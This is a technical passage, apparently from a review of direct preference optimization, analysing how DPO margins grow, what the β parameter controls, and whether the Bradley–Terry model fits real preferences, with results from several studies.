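Azar and colleagues tested the total order with a policy that was a softmax over three adjustable numbers, one for each response. They trained it on the three labels for 18,000 steps with the optimizer Adam, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine records drawn with replacement, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing the top response at every regularisation strength they tried. Their own loss, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), gives the log-ratio gap a finite target, and it kept the policy near the reference model when the regularisation was strong.

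Ford's condition predicts this result. The confidence intervals are almost too narrow to see in the plots, but every seed used the same three labels, so the intervals reflect only the randomness of training. The experiment also used more training than usual. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can move each parameter by about 180 in 18,000 steps, and a log-ratio gap of only 14 multiplies the odds by about a million.

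In another experiment, Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero, whatever the regularisation. This result is hard to reconcile with the dataset they print, which has only two records, y₁ over y₂ and y₂ over y₁. Like a tie entered once in each order, these records give the lowest DPO loss when the margin between y₁ and y₂ is zero, and the parameter for y₃ cancels out of the loss. A policy that started at the reference model would stay there, apart from small fluctuations when a batch contained more of one record than the other.

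The printed dataset is probably a mistake. Two records, one in which y₂ lost to y₁ and one in which it lost to y₃, would match the rest of the description, where nobody compared y₁ with y₃ and training disturbs only one response's probability. With those records, DPO would push y₂'s probability towards zero at any β. So although the experiment as printed doesn't support the general claim, the claim is sound for a response that has lost at least once and never won. Azar and colleagues are right that such responses are common when the dataset is small and there are many possible responses.

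### How fast the margin grows

No training run reaches an infinite margin. For one pair with one label, *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out how far it gets. The derivation treats Δ as the only adjustable quantity and gradient descent as a continuous process, so that Δ grows at the rate given by the gradient:

dΔ/dt = β/(1 + e^(βΔ)).

Here t is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If Δ starts at zero, the solution is

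m + e^m = 1 + β²t.

Once the margin m is large, e^m is much bigger than m, so m is approximately log(β²t). The margin has no upper limit, but each doubling of training time adds only log 2, or about 0.69.

| Margin m | β²t needed | Training time compared with m = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.26 times |
| 1.39 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 152 | 35 times |
| 10 | 22,035 | about 5,000 times |

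*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives a finite margin in a different way, by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient βσ(−m) falls below some tolerance g. This tolerance stands for update noise, learning-rate decay and the limited number of steps. The margin at that point is log(β/g − 1). For β = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a margin of 2.2 and a tolerance of 0.001 gives 4.6. The formula gives an idealised upper limit for a single pair, not a prediction of the average margin in a real run.

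In both calculations, the size of the final margin depends on how long and how precisely the developer trains. It doesn't depend on p, which affects only which response the single label favours. If the developer stops at β²t = 4.4, a pair with one label has a margin of 1.39 in size. This is the correct size for a pair with p = 0.8, but near-ties and pairs on which everyone agrees would have it too. A fifth of the pairs with p = 0.8 would be at −1.39 because their label favours the less preferred response. Early stopping limits the policy's confidence equally on all these pairs, however much people agree about them.

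*Margin Dynamics* also finds that the margin settles at a stable finite value when labels are noisy. But the proof replaces each record's label with its average over the noise, which is accurate only when there are many labels to average. If a pair has only one label, nothing stops its margin from growing.

In RLHF, the separate reward model can similarly limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. Azar and colleagues observe that when the labels for a pair are unanimous, reward models in practice underfit, giving finite rewards where an exact fit would require infinite ones. The KL penalty therefore still has an effect when the policy trains on those rewards. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Stopping DPO training early can serve the same purpose, but one stopping point has to suit every pair. In a simplified model that treats text as a bag of words, Fisch and colleagues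 find that pairs of similar responses degrade sooner than pairs of distinct ones, so stopping in time for the similar pairs may leave the rest undertrained.

### Averaging over similar pairs

So far, we have treated each pair's margin as separate. In a language model, the same parameters determine all the margins, so a single label on one pair can help estimate the margins of others.

A dataset might have 100 pairs with one label each, where the first response is always longer than the second by the same amount and annotators preferred the longer response in 80 pairs. If the policy could respond only to length, it would have to give every pair the same margin, and the total loss would be the same as for one pair with those 100 labels. The best margin would be 1.39. Single labels on different pairs would produce the right preference probability because the policy couldn't distinguish the pairs.

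If the policy can also respond to something unique in each pair, such as an unusual word, it can keep a preference for length and add a correction for each of the 20 exceptions. Every margin then has the same sign as its label, and scaling up all the margins always lowers the loss.

Researchers have studied this situation closely in logistic regression, where each margin is a weighted sum of features and training adjusts the weights. The data are linearly separable if some set of weights gives every margin the right sign. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that when there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights classify all the training data correctly.

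*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent on such data, with a small enough fixed learning rate and any starting point, drives the training loss to zero and every margin to infinity. The weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, as in the one-pair calculation, while their proportions approach those of the "max-margin" solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights. The smallest margins grow by about 0.69 each time the number of steps doubles, and the others grow by at least as much.

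Soudry and colleagues also showed that the loss on held-out data eventually rises if the max-margin solution misclassifies even one held-out example. In a run on the CIFAR-10 image-classification dataset, training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 between epochs 50 and 4,000. Validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the same period, but validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that developers should watch the validation error and not be alarmed by the rising loss, since the growing weights change the model's confidence without changing which class it predicts.

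That advice doesn't apply to DPO. When 80% of people prefer the first response, a fifth of held-out labels will contradict even a perfect ranking, so the held-out loss is bound to rise if the margins keep growing. The size of the margin also matters, because a policy that ranks every pair correctly but has a margin of 10 when the correct margin is 1.39 has moved much too far from the reference model.

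The theorem covers linear models and a few special cases of deep networks, such as training a single layer, but not the training of a whole language model. The optimizer also complicates the comparison. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the steps shrink much less than the gradients do. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, for linear logistic regression trained with Adam, the training loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate decays as the inverse square root of the number of steps, the margins grow at least in proportion to the square root of that number, which is far faster than logarithmic growth.

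This faster growth ends when the gradients become as small as the constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, usually 10⁻⁸. In the one-pair model with β = 0.1, that happens at a margin of about 16. The figure of 0.69 per doubling therefore applies to plain gradient descent, and Adam can exceed it over the range of margins that matters.

The number of passes through the data also matters. In the first epoch, each record is a new sample from the population, so the average update follows the population loss, which is lowest when the implicit reward margin equals the log-odds of the preference. From the second epoch on, the records repeat, and the updates follow the loss on those particular labels. A model large enough to separate the labels can then lower that loss by memorising which response won.

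### Dataset size and repeated epochs

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) ran an early test with a language model in *The Paradox of Preference*. They trained the chat model Zephyr-7B on 5,240 conversations labeled by both humans and GPT-4 Turbo, and also on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback and SHP (preferences drawn from Reddit comments). Each run lasted two to three epochs with β = 0.1. They evaluated the trained models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 6.75 before this training.

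| Share of data | DPO, human labels | DPO, GPT-4 Turbo labels | IPO, human labels | IPO, GPT-4 Turbo labels | DPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.82 | 6.79 | 6.93 | 6.95 | 7.38 | 6.12 |
| 50% | 6.90 | 6.88 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 7.31 | 6.24 |
| 75% | 6.54 | 6.76 | 6.30 | 5.74 | 7.42 | 6.44 |
| 100% | 6.72 | 6.99 | 5.48 | 5.13 | 7.23 | 6.44 |

DPO improved steadily with more data only on SHP, where every score was below the starting model's. IPO got much worse with more data, although the decline on human labels disappeared after Devanathan and colleagues tuned β. Every run used a similar number of epochs, so a run on all the data had about four times as many training steps as a run on a quarter of it. The comparison therefore can't separate more data from longer training, which could have opposite effects on the scores.

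The recorded DPO training loss is more informative about margins. The table converts each loss into the margin that would produce it if every record had the same margin.

| Training completed | Loss, human labels | Equivalent margin | Loss, GPT-4 Turbo labels | Equivalent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.283 | 1.1 | 0.212 | 1.4 |
| Half | 0.057 | 2.8 | 0.037 | 3.3 |
| Three quarters | 0.038 | 3.3 | 0.024 | 3.7 |
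| All | 0.031 | 3.5 | 0.018 | 4.0 |

Between the halfway point and the end of training, the equivalent margin grew by 0.6 with human labels and 0.7 with GPT-4 Turbo labels. The one-pair calculation predicts growth of 0.69 when the amount of training doubles, but the close match may be partly luck, since the optimizer was Adam and the learning rate was falling. The margin grew much more between the one-quarter point and the halfway point, when the model finished its first pass through the data.

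The final loss is also far too low for a policy that had learned only how often people prefer each response. If every pair had p = 0.8, such a policy's loss couldn't fall below 0.50. A loss of 0.031 would require people to agree on about 99.5% of comparisons, but annotators in the Skywork relabelling exercise matched earlier labels about 80% of the time. The model had almost certainly fitted individual labels. Training used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 and fewer than 1,000 steps, so each parameter moved very little compared with the three-response experiments, but the changes were spread over 7 billion parameters.

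Devanathan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether this was overfitting. They report in the abstract that DPO showed none, but in the results section they say it did overfit with human labels at β = 0.1, where the MT-Bench score fell from 6.74 at the halfway point to 6.72 at the end. A change that small isn't evidence either way, and MT-Bench measures answer quality, which can stay the same while the margins move well past the log-odds.

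*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) later looked at data size in a narrower setting. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on growing sets of preference pairs, to make the model hold on to correct answers when a user argues against them. When the pairs taught only resistance, adding more soon made little difference to how often the model gave up correct answers, but the model kept getting worse at accepting valid corrections.

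*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) covers the opposite extreme, with a small model that writes sonnets. The model was scored with chrF, which measures how many character sequences its output shares with the real poem. DPO on 65 pairs, all from prompts the model hadn't seen in its earlier fine-tuning, raised the score by 0.28, to 41.74. The researchers then built 325 pairs from 65 prompts by adding more rejected continuations for each, and the model did best before any DPO training. These extra pairs add losing responses but no disagreement about the winner, so in Ford's terms they do nothing to make the best margins finite. The differences are too small, and the setting too unusual, to support much more than the study's conclusion that DPO offers little at this scale.

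The clearest evidence on epochs comes from a control experiment in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback for one or two epochs. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs fell from 71.2% after one epoch to 68.4% after two. The score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model's rewards rank the better of two responses higher, fell from 75.5 to 73.3. Two DPO variants that build a required margin into the loss declined about as much on both measures.

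The second pass made the implicit reward both overconfident about new pairs and worse at ranking them. In contrast, the error rate of Soudry and colleagues' image classifier kept improving while its validation loss rose. The second pass had a less consistent effect on the policies' outputs. When UltraRM, a separate reward model, judged them, the win rate rose from 54.9% to 57.6% for one variant and fell from 61.3% to 56.1% for the other.

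## What does β control?

Published descriptions of β contradict each other on whether raising it makes the policy more cautious or more aggressive. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, treats a small β as aggressive, because the policy then needs a larger log-ratio gap to express the same difference in reward. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, write that larger values produce stronger updates and that smaller values anchor the policy to the reference model.

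Both papers are right about part of what happens, because β does three jobs.

In the original RLHF objective, β is the KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reward is fixed before the policy starts training, and the best policy's log-ratio gap for a pair is the reward difference divided by β, so doubling β halves the gap.

In the DPO loss, which has no KL term or ready-made reward, β multiplies the log-ratio gap to give a margin. Whatever β is, the margin that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of the preference, so β only sets the gap needed to reach it. For an 80% preference, that gap is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 139 at β = 0.01.

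β also multiplies the gradient. The derivative with respect to Δ, −βσ(−βΔ), starts at −β/2. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a fixed learning rate, doubling β therefore doubles the size of the first step.

Rho describes the policy that training would reach at the optimum, which is further from the reference policy when β is small. He et al. describe how strongly each record affects the training update, and early in training this effect is stronger when β is large.

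### When a larger β pushes harder

The size of one record's push on Δ is βσ(−βΔ). Its derivative with respect to β, at a fixed gap, is

σ(−m)(1 − mσ(m)).

This is positive while mσ(m) is below 1, or when the margin m is below about 1.28. Raising β strengthens the push until the margin reaches that value, then weakens it because the model already nearly fits the record. The table gives the push for three values of β.

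| Gap Δ | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.0007 | practically 0 |

At β = 0.5, the record starts with the strongest push but has almost none left at a gap of 20, where the margin is 10. At β = 0.02, the push starts weak but has lost only about half its strength at a gap of 50.

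Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe the same effect as a filter. A larger β strengthens the gradient on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order and removes it from pairs that are already far apart in the correct order. They use SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over the length of the response, so their β isn't on the same scale as DPO's. The argument also applies to DPO because both losses apply −log σ to β times a gap.

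β cannot limit the margin when the labels for a pair are unanimous, because the best margin is then infinite for every β above zero. A different β changes how fast training approaches a given margin and how far the policy has moved when it gets there.

### The KL coefficient and annotator noise

So far the KL coefficient and the conversion factor have been the same number. They separate once annotators can be more or less noisy. Write λ for the KL coefficient and s for the noise scale, the inverse of the annotator reliability described earlier, so that an annotator prefers the first response with probability

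σ((r₁ − r₂)/s).

The best policy for KL coefficient λ satisfies r₁ − r₂ = λΔ, and substituting that gives a preference probability of σ(λΔ/s). The coefficient in the DPO loss is therefore

β = λ/s.

The standard derivation sets s to 1, which hides the second quantity. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, a 2026 preprint by Ivan Kruzhilov, points out that preference data identify only the ratio.

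Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first response. One developer assumes s = 1 and chooses λ = 0.1, so the reward difference is 1.39 and the best gap is 1.39/0.1 = 13.9. Another developer thinks the annotators are twice as noisy, with s = 2, and chooses λ = 0.2. The same 80% then implies a reward difference of 2.77, and the best gap is still 2.77/0.2 = 13.9. Both developers train with β = λ/s = 0.1, get the same loss on every record and end with the same policy. More labels would not show which of them was right about the annotators, because that requires outside information that fixes the scale of the reward.

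With λ held fixed, noisier annotators therefore require a smaller β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. This is because an 80% majority among unreliable annotators implies a larger difference in quality than the same majority among reliable ones. Developers usually have the opposite instinct and treat noisy labels as a reason to stay close to the reference model. That instinct is about errors from having few labels, which the formula ignores because it assumes p is known. The formula also assumes the same noise scale for every prompt.

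### Where training stops

No run reaches the optimum exactly, so the gradient multiplier affects the final policy as well as the speed of training. Kruzhilov models this with the stopping tolerance from the previous section, called g there and δ from here on. Dividing the margin at which the push falls to δ by β gives the gap:

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/δ − 1).

With δ = 0.0006, close to the value that Kruzhilov fits to an experiment, the formula gives:

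| β | β/δ − 1 | Margin at stopping | Gap Δ* at stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 424 |
| 0.01 | 15.7 | 2.75 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 166 | 5.11 | 51 |

The margin always grows with β, but only logarithmically. If β is at or below 2δ (here 0.0012), the initial push of β/2 is no larger than the tolerance, and the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the gap, unlike the margin, grows with β only up to a maximum of 464 at β ≈ 4.6δ (here 0.0028), then shrinks. The margin at that maximum is 1.28, which is also the margin at which a larger β stops strengthening the push.

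A fixed training time can produce the same shape as a stopping tolerance. In the one-pair equation from *Margin Dynamics*, m + e^m = 1 + β²t, t is the training time. For a fixed t, the gap m/β is small when β is very small or very large, and it is largest at the β for which the margin m is exactly 2. The policy doesn't have time to move far when β is very small, and it needs only a small change to reach a high margin when β is very large. A peak in the middle of a β sweep is therefore better evidence for the general account of β's competing effects than for a stopping tolerance in particular.

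### A sweep over β

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B on the human preferences in HelpSteer3. The training set had 36,299 pairs, with ties removed. The runs used SGD at a learning rate of 0.0002 for six epochs, and the main comparison averages results over four or five random seeds (the paper gives both numbers).

As predicted, β acted as a multiplier on the gradient. At the first logged step, the size of the gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

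The final policies also followed the predicted shape. KL per token is the KL divergence from the reference model divided by response length. Kruzhilov estimated it from responses the trained policy generated for 256 held-out prompts, and measured the average gap on 1,920 held-out pairs. The last two columns below show the result of the stopping formula with δ = 0.0006 and the measured gap multiplied by β.

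| β | KL per token | Average gap | Gap from the formula | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 174 | 0.91 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 64 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 | 3.7 |

The policy moved further from its starting point at β = 0.002 than at β = 0.01, with a KL per token of 0.83 against 0.54. KL differed by only about 0.01 between seeds, so chance does not explain the gap. But at β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved, although β's role as the KL coefficient would suggest that it should move the furthest.

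The formula predicts the size of the gaps less well. Most measured gaps are between a quarter and a third of the predicted ones. Kruzhilov treats the prediction as an upper limit for one ideal pair and fits a separate scale factor of 0.35 to the averages. The value of δ comes from the position of the peak in this sweep, so that position is not independent evidence for the formula. A second estimate of δ, from the shape of the whole curve, gave 0.00064 instead of 0.0006, but it used the same runs.

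The policy still changes inside the dead zone. The run at β = 0.001, which lies in that zone, reached a KL per token of 0.35, more than the run at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov suggests that random variation in the updates can still move the policy. But random movement alone would not raise the preferred response over the rejected one by an average of 28 on pairs the model had never trained on. A simpler explanation is that a small gradient slows training without stopping it, as the one-pair equation implies.

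The last column matters for anyone who reads the implicit reward as a measure of preference. At β = 0.0025 the policy had moved furthest from the reference model, but its average margin was only 0.38, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 59%. At β = 0.3 the policy had hardly moved, and its average margin of 3.7 corresponds to 98%. The gaps at β = 0.0025 had a long tail. Their median was 87, well below the mean of 152, and one pair in twenty had a gap of about 700 or more.

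### Why AdamW hides part of the effect

The sweep used SGD. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for language models, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, so β cancels except in its effect on the constant 10⁻⁸ in the denominator. That constant acts like 10⁻⁸/β, which is large only if β is tiny.

Kruzhilov uses logged gradients to estimate the β at which the constant halves the steps. At the start of training, this threshold was about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 0.00001 for a Mamba-2 model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Both thresholds fell sharply as gradients grew during training. Usual settings of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, are at least 900 times larger.

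AdamW runs at β = 0.000001 and below stayed close to the reference model over six epochs on UltraFeedback, while a run at β = 0.001 clearly learned. Nobody would normally choose values as small as 0.000001, so the result is more a confirmation of the mechanism than evidence of a practical danger. With AdamW and an ordinary β, the first steps are about the same size whatever β is, and a run with a larger β reaches any given margin at a smaller gap, so the view of β as a brake on the policy's movement is close to correct.

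There are other reasons to be cautious about generalizing these results. The paper is a preprint by a single author. All of the runs used models with between 2.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. The position of the peak depends on this setup, though the algebra of the gradient multiplier doesn't.

### Equal losses, different policies

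The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and Δ. A gap of Δ = 100 at β = 0.01 and a gap of Δ = 50 at β = 0.02 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, even though the first policy's log-odds changed twice as much. Two training runs can therefore have the same loss curve and produce quite different models.

Kruzhilov built pairs of runs to show this, adjusting the learning rate so that its product with β was the same in both. On UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B trained with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 in one run, and with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate in the other. The results after six epochs, averaged over four seeds, were:

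| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out DPO loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as a judge, here Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The policy that stayed closer to the reference model scored about 14 points higher, although the two policies had almost identical losses. It also scored about 2 points higher on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

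On HelpSteer3, runs at β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 had similar losses, 0.583 and 0.585, but their KL per token was 0.085 and 0.008, a ratio of about 10. This ratio is less reliable than the threefold one on UltraFeedback because it comes from a single seed and the smaller KL is close to the measurement error. After one epoch, the measured KL for that same run was negative, which is impossible for the true value.

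A threefold difference is about what the algebra implies. For small changes in a policy, the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the log-ratios. If two runs have equal margins and one has half the β, its log-ratios are twice as large and its KL should be about four times as large. On UltraFeedback, the KL ratio stayed between 2.9 and 4.1. In another pair of runs, with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, β differed by a factor of three, so the expected ratio was 9 and the measured ratio was between 6 and 8.

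Matching the losses did not always work. On Anthropic's data, with β at 0.005 and 0.015, the held-out losses differed by up to 0.03 and the training losses remained different. By then, both policies were far from the reference model, with a KL of at least 1 per token.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it starts at zero:

(1/β) log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

The derivative with respect to Δ is now −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. Under the same stopping rule, the gap falls steadily as β rises, with no dead zone or peak in the middle. Loss values also reflect the gap. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, close to the expected ratio of two.

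For any β above zero, this normalised loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss, so the best margin for a unanimous pair is still infinite. With SGD, using the normalised loss is equivalent to running DPO with a different learning rate. If β = 0.01, a normalised run at a learning rate of 0.000002 takes the same steps as a DPO run at 0.0002. Consistent with this, eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval. As β approaches zero, the normalised loss becomes −Δ/2, and the strength of a record's training signal no longer depends on its gap. In AdamW runs, that setting was less stable than any positive β.

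### Different β for different pairs

A single β applies the same conversion to every pair in the dataset. Several methods vary it, mostly because large and small differences in quality seem to need different values. The evidence they cite most is from β-DPO, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues. Fan and colleagues reproduce its win rates for models trained on pairs with a small or a large difference in quality:

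| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Large difference | 7% | 28% | 31% |

As Rho summarises their reasoning, pairs with an obvious winner need a high β to prevent overfitting, and pairs with a subtle difference need a low β so that the policy learns the difference at all. β-DPO therefore sets β separately for each batch, by the rule

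β_batch = β(1 + a(average Δ − Δ₀)),

where a is between 0 and 1 and Δ₀ is a threshold. Batches with large gaps get a larger β, which weakens the push on records whose margins have already passed 1.28. β-DPO also favours records with gaps near the threshold when it samples from each batch, so it trains less on both easy pairs and probable labelling errors.

Rho objects that one value of β has to suit every pair in a mixed batch, and that the rule can make β negative. With a = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 5, for example, any batch with an average gap below 3 would get a negative β, and training would push the policy towards the rejected responses.

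Rho's own method, MADPO, leaves β alone and changes the weight of each record. It first trains a separate reward model. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a lead of h over the loser, the record's weight is

σ(ch)/σ(h),

where c is above 1 for small leads and below 1 for large ones. The intention is to make the policy's best margin c times the reward model's margin, which exaggerates subtle preferences and shrinks obvious ones.

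Rho tested MADPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 test prompts. MADPO's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Its lead over β-DPO was 2 to 11 points. A language model judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. Rho tuned each method's base β over the values 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

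Most of the gain came from small-lead pairs. A version that only amplified them beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO and 48 to 52 for a version that only dampened obvious pairs. Rho compares the amplification to a low β, but the amplification also discounts labels that disagree with the reward model, which changing β cannot do. When c = 3 and the reward model gives the first response a lead of 1, a record that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.30, and a record that disagrees gets 0.18. This discounting may explain the improvement as well as any change in the target margin does.

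The dampening half is weaker in theory than Rho claims. To keep the weights from growing too large, MADPO gives a weight of 1 to any record that contradicts a large lead. Suppose the reward model correctly gives a pair a lead of 8, beyond a threshold of 7, and c is 0.5, so the intended best margin is 4. With the weight on contradicting records fixed at 1, the best margin is instead log(σ(4)/σ(−8)), or 7.98, almost the same as the 8 it would be with no dampening. If the pair has only one label, the best margin is infinite under any positive weight.

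He and colleagues assign each pair its own β before training. Three language models, each with three prompts, rate the size of the difference between the responses and their confidence that the recorded winner is better. The product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, sets β between 0.03 and 0.3. A pair gets a β near 0.3 if the models confidently judge one response unsafe, and near 0.03 if the difference is a doubtful one in style.

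This resembles β-DPO in giving clear-cut pairs a high β, but for the opposite reason. Wu and colleagues want to restrain the policy on those pairs, while He and colleagues want those pairs to influence it more. The effect depends on how far training goes. At the start, a record with β = 0.3 gets ten times the gradient weight of one with β = 0.03. AdamW cancels only a factor that all records in a batch share, so this difference remains. At the optimum, though, the lower β gives the larger change. For the same 80% preference, the best gap is 4.6 at β = 0.3 and 46 at β = 0.03, so the policy would eventually change most on the pairs about which the annotating models were least confident.

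He and colleagues applied the method to 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For two of the four models, it had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO with a single tuned β. This result is modest, but the method avoids a separate search over β for each model.

Varying β by pair also removes the single scale that makes implicit rewards comparable. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for y₁ over y₂, 1 for y₂ over y₃ and 2 for y₁ over y₃, which is consistent with Bradley–Terry. With β = 0.1 on the first two pairs and 0.2 on the last, the loss on each pair is lowest when the gap in log(π/π_ref) is 10. But the gap between y₁ and y₃ is the sum of the other two, so if they are 10, it must be 20. This conflict doesn't arise in datasets where each response appears in only one pair.

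Fan and colleagues try to remove β with ξ-DPO, which divides the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. Any scale factor, such as β, cancels, and the ratio lies between −1 and 1. Training then moves the ratio toward a target ξ, which they take from a high percentile of the ratios before training. They report large improvements over existing methods. A developer still has to choose the percentile, and the paper recommends different ones for data with small and large quality differences.

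### Choosing β

Published values of β vary widely. Rho searched between 0.01 and 0.1, He and colleagues used 0.03 to 0.3, and Kruzhilov found the largest movement at about 0.0025. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used 0.02 by default and tried values from 0.1 down to 0.002. These values aren't interchangeable, because each was used with a particular optimizer, learning rate and length of training.

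The work of Raychev and colleagues also shows that a policy can get much worse while β stays fixed. They trained models to write stories with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs and a judge model labels them. With β at 0.02 throughout, one policy climbed to an Elo rating of 803, according to a larger reference judge, but had fallen to 501 by step 460.

Developers should therefore tune β together with the learning rate. With SGD, a sweep over β at one learning rate changes both the best gap and the step size, so its result can't be attributed to either one alone. Making the learning rate proportional to 1/β keeps the size of the first step the same, so that mainly the conversion varies. With AdamW and an ordinary β, this correction is unnecessary, but the learning rate and the number of epochs still determine how close each margin gets to its best value or how far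 it overshoots.

To compare the resulting policies, a developer should measure the KL divergence on the policy's own responses and the mean, median and extremes of the gaps on held-out pairs. The held-out DPO loss can be compared across values of β to judge how well the margins predict people's choices, but it doesn't measure how far the policy moved. Kruzhilov also reports a version of the held-out loss that leaves out the reference model and sets β to 1 for every run. This loss falls whenever the policy separates the two responses more, so a policy can get a lower loss by moving further even if the movement doesn't help.

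Output quality needs to be tested separately from held-out loss. In the UltraFeedback comparison, β = 0.01 had the lower held-out loss by 0.0009, but its policy scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

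## Does the Bradley–Terry model describe real preferences?

A single pair of responses cannot contradict the Bradley–Terry model. Whatever share of people prefer the first response, some difference between the two rewards reproduces it, though the difference must be infinite if the preference is unanimous. The model can be tested only on several comparisons together, because one set of rewards has to fit them all. Most DPO datasets compare each response only once, so they can't show whether such rewards exist. DPO still depends on the assumption, because the policy generalizes from each comparison to other responses.

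Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the model's assumptions about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility. An annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and always picks the response with the higher total. Preferences look random only because developers draw annotators at random. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution.

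This account assumes that each response has a single reward, that a logistic function links rewards to preferences, that the amount of noise is the same for every prompt, and that labels from different annotators can be pooled. Chatbot arenas, which use Bradley–Terry to rank language models rather than individual responses, have enough data to test some of these assumptions. Sun and colleagues describe an arena with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

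### A single reward for each response

Suppose 90% of people prefer a to b, 90% prefer b to c, and 90% prefer c to a. Each preference has log-odds of 2.2. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two imply log-odds of 4.4 for a over c, but the true value is −2.2. If the data contain equal numbers of the three comparisons, DPO's best fit gives all three responses the same reward, as it did for the earlier cycle of three single labels. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as if people were indifferent among the responses. The average loss is 0.69, whereas predicting the true preference rates would give 0.33.

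A cycle this strong requires at least 70% of people to hold the whole cycle themselves, because anyone who can rank the three responses agrees with at most two of the three preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Someone might choose a over b for accuracy, b over c for clarity and c over a for tone. Weaker cycles can arise even when every person's preferences are consistent. If a third of the population ranks the responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a and the rest c, a, b, then two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a.

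The General Preference Model can represent cycles. It replaces the reward difference with a score computed from both responses together, and swapping the responses reverses the score's sign (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2026). For example, each response could be an arrow in a plane, and the score could depend on the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart then reproduce the 90% cycle exactly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it and tested them on cyclic preferences. The general model was almost perfectly accurate. The Bradley–Terry model inevitably did much worse, because no ranking can match all the preferences in a cycle. The test doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

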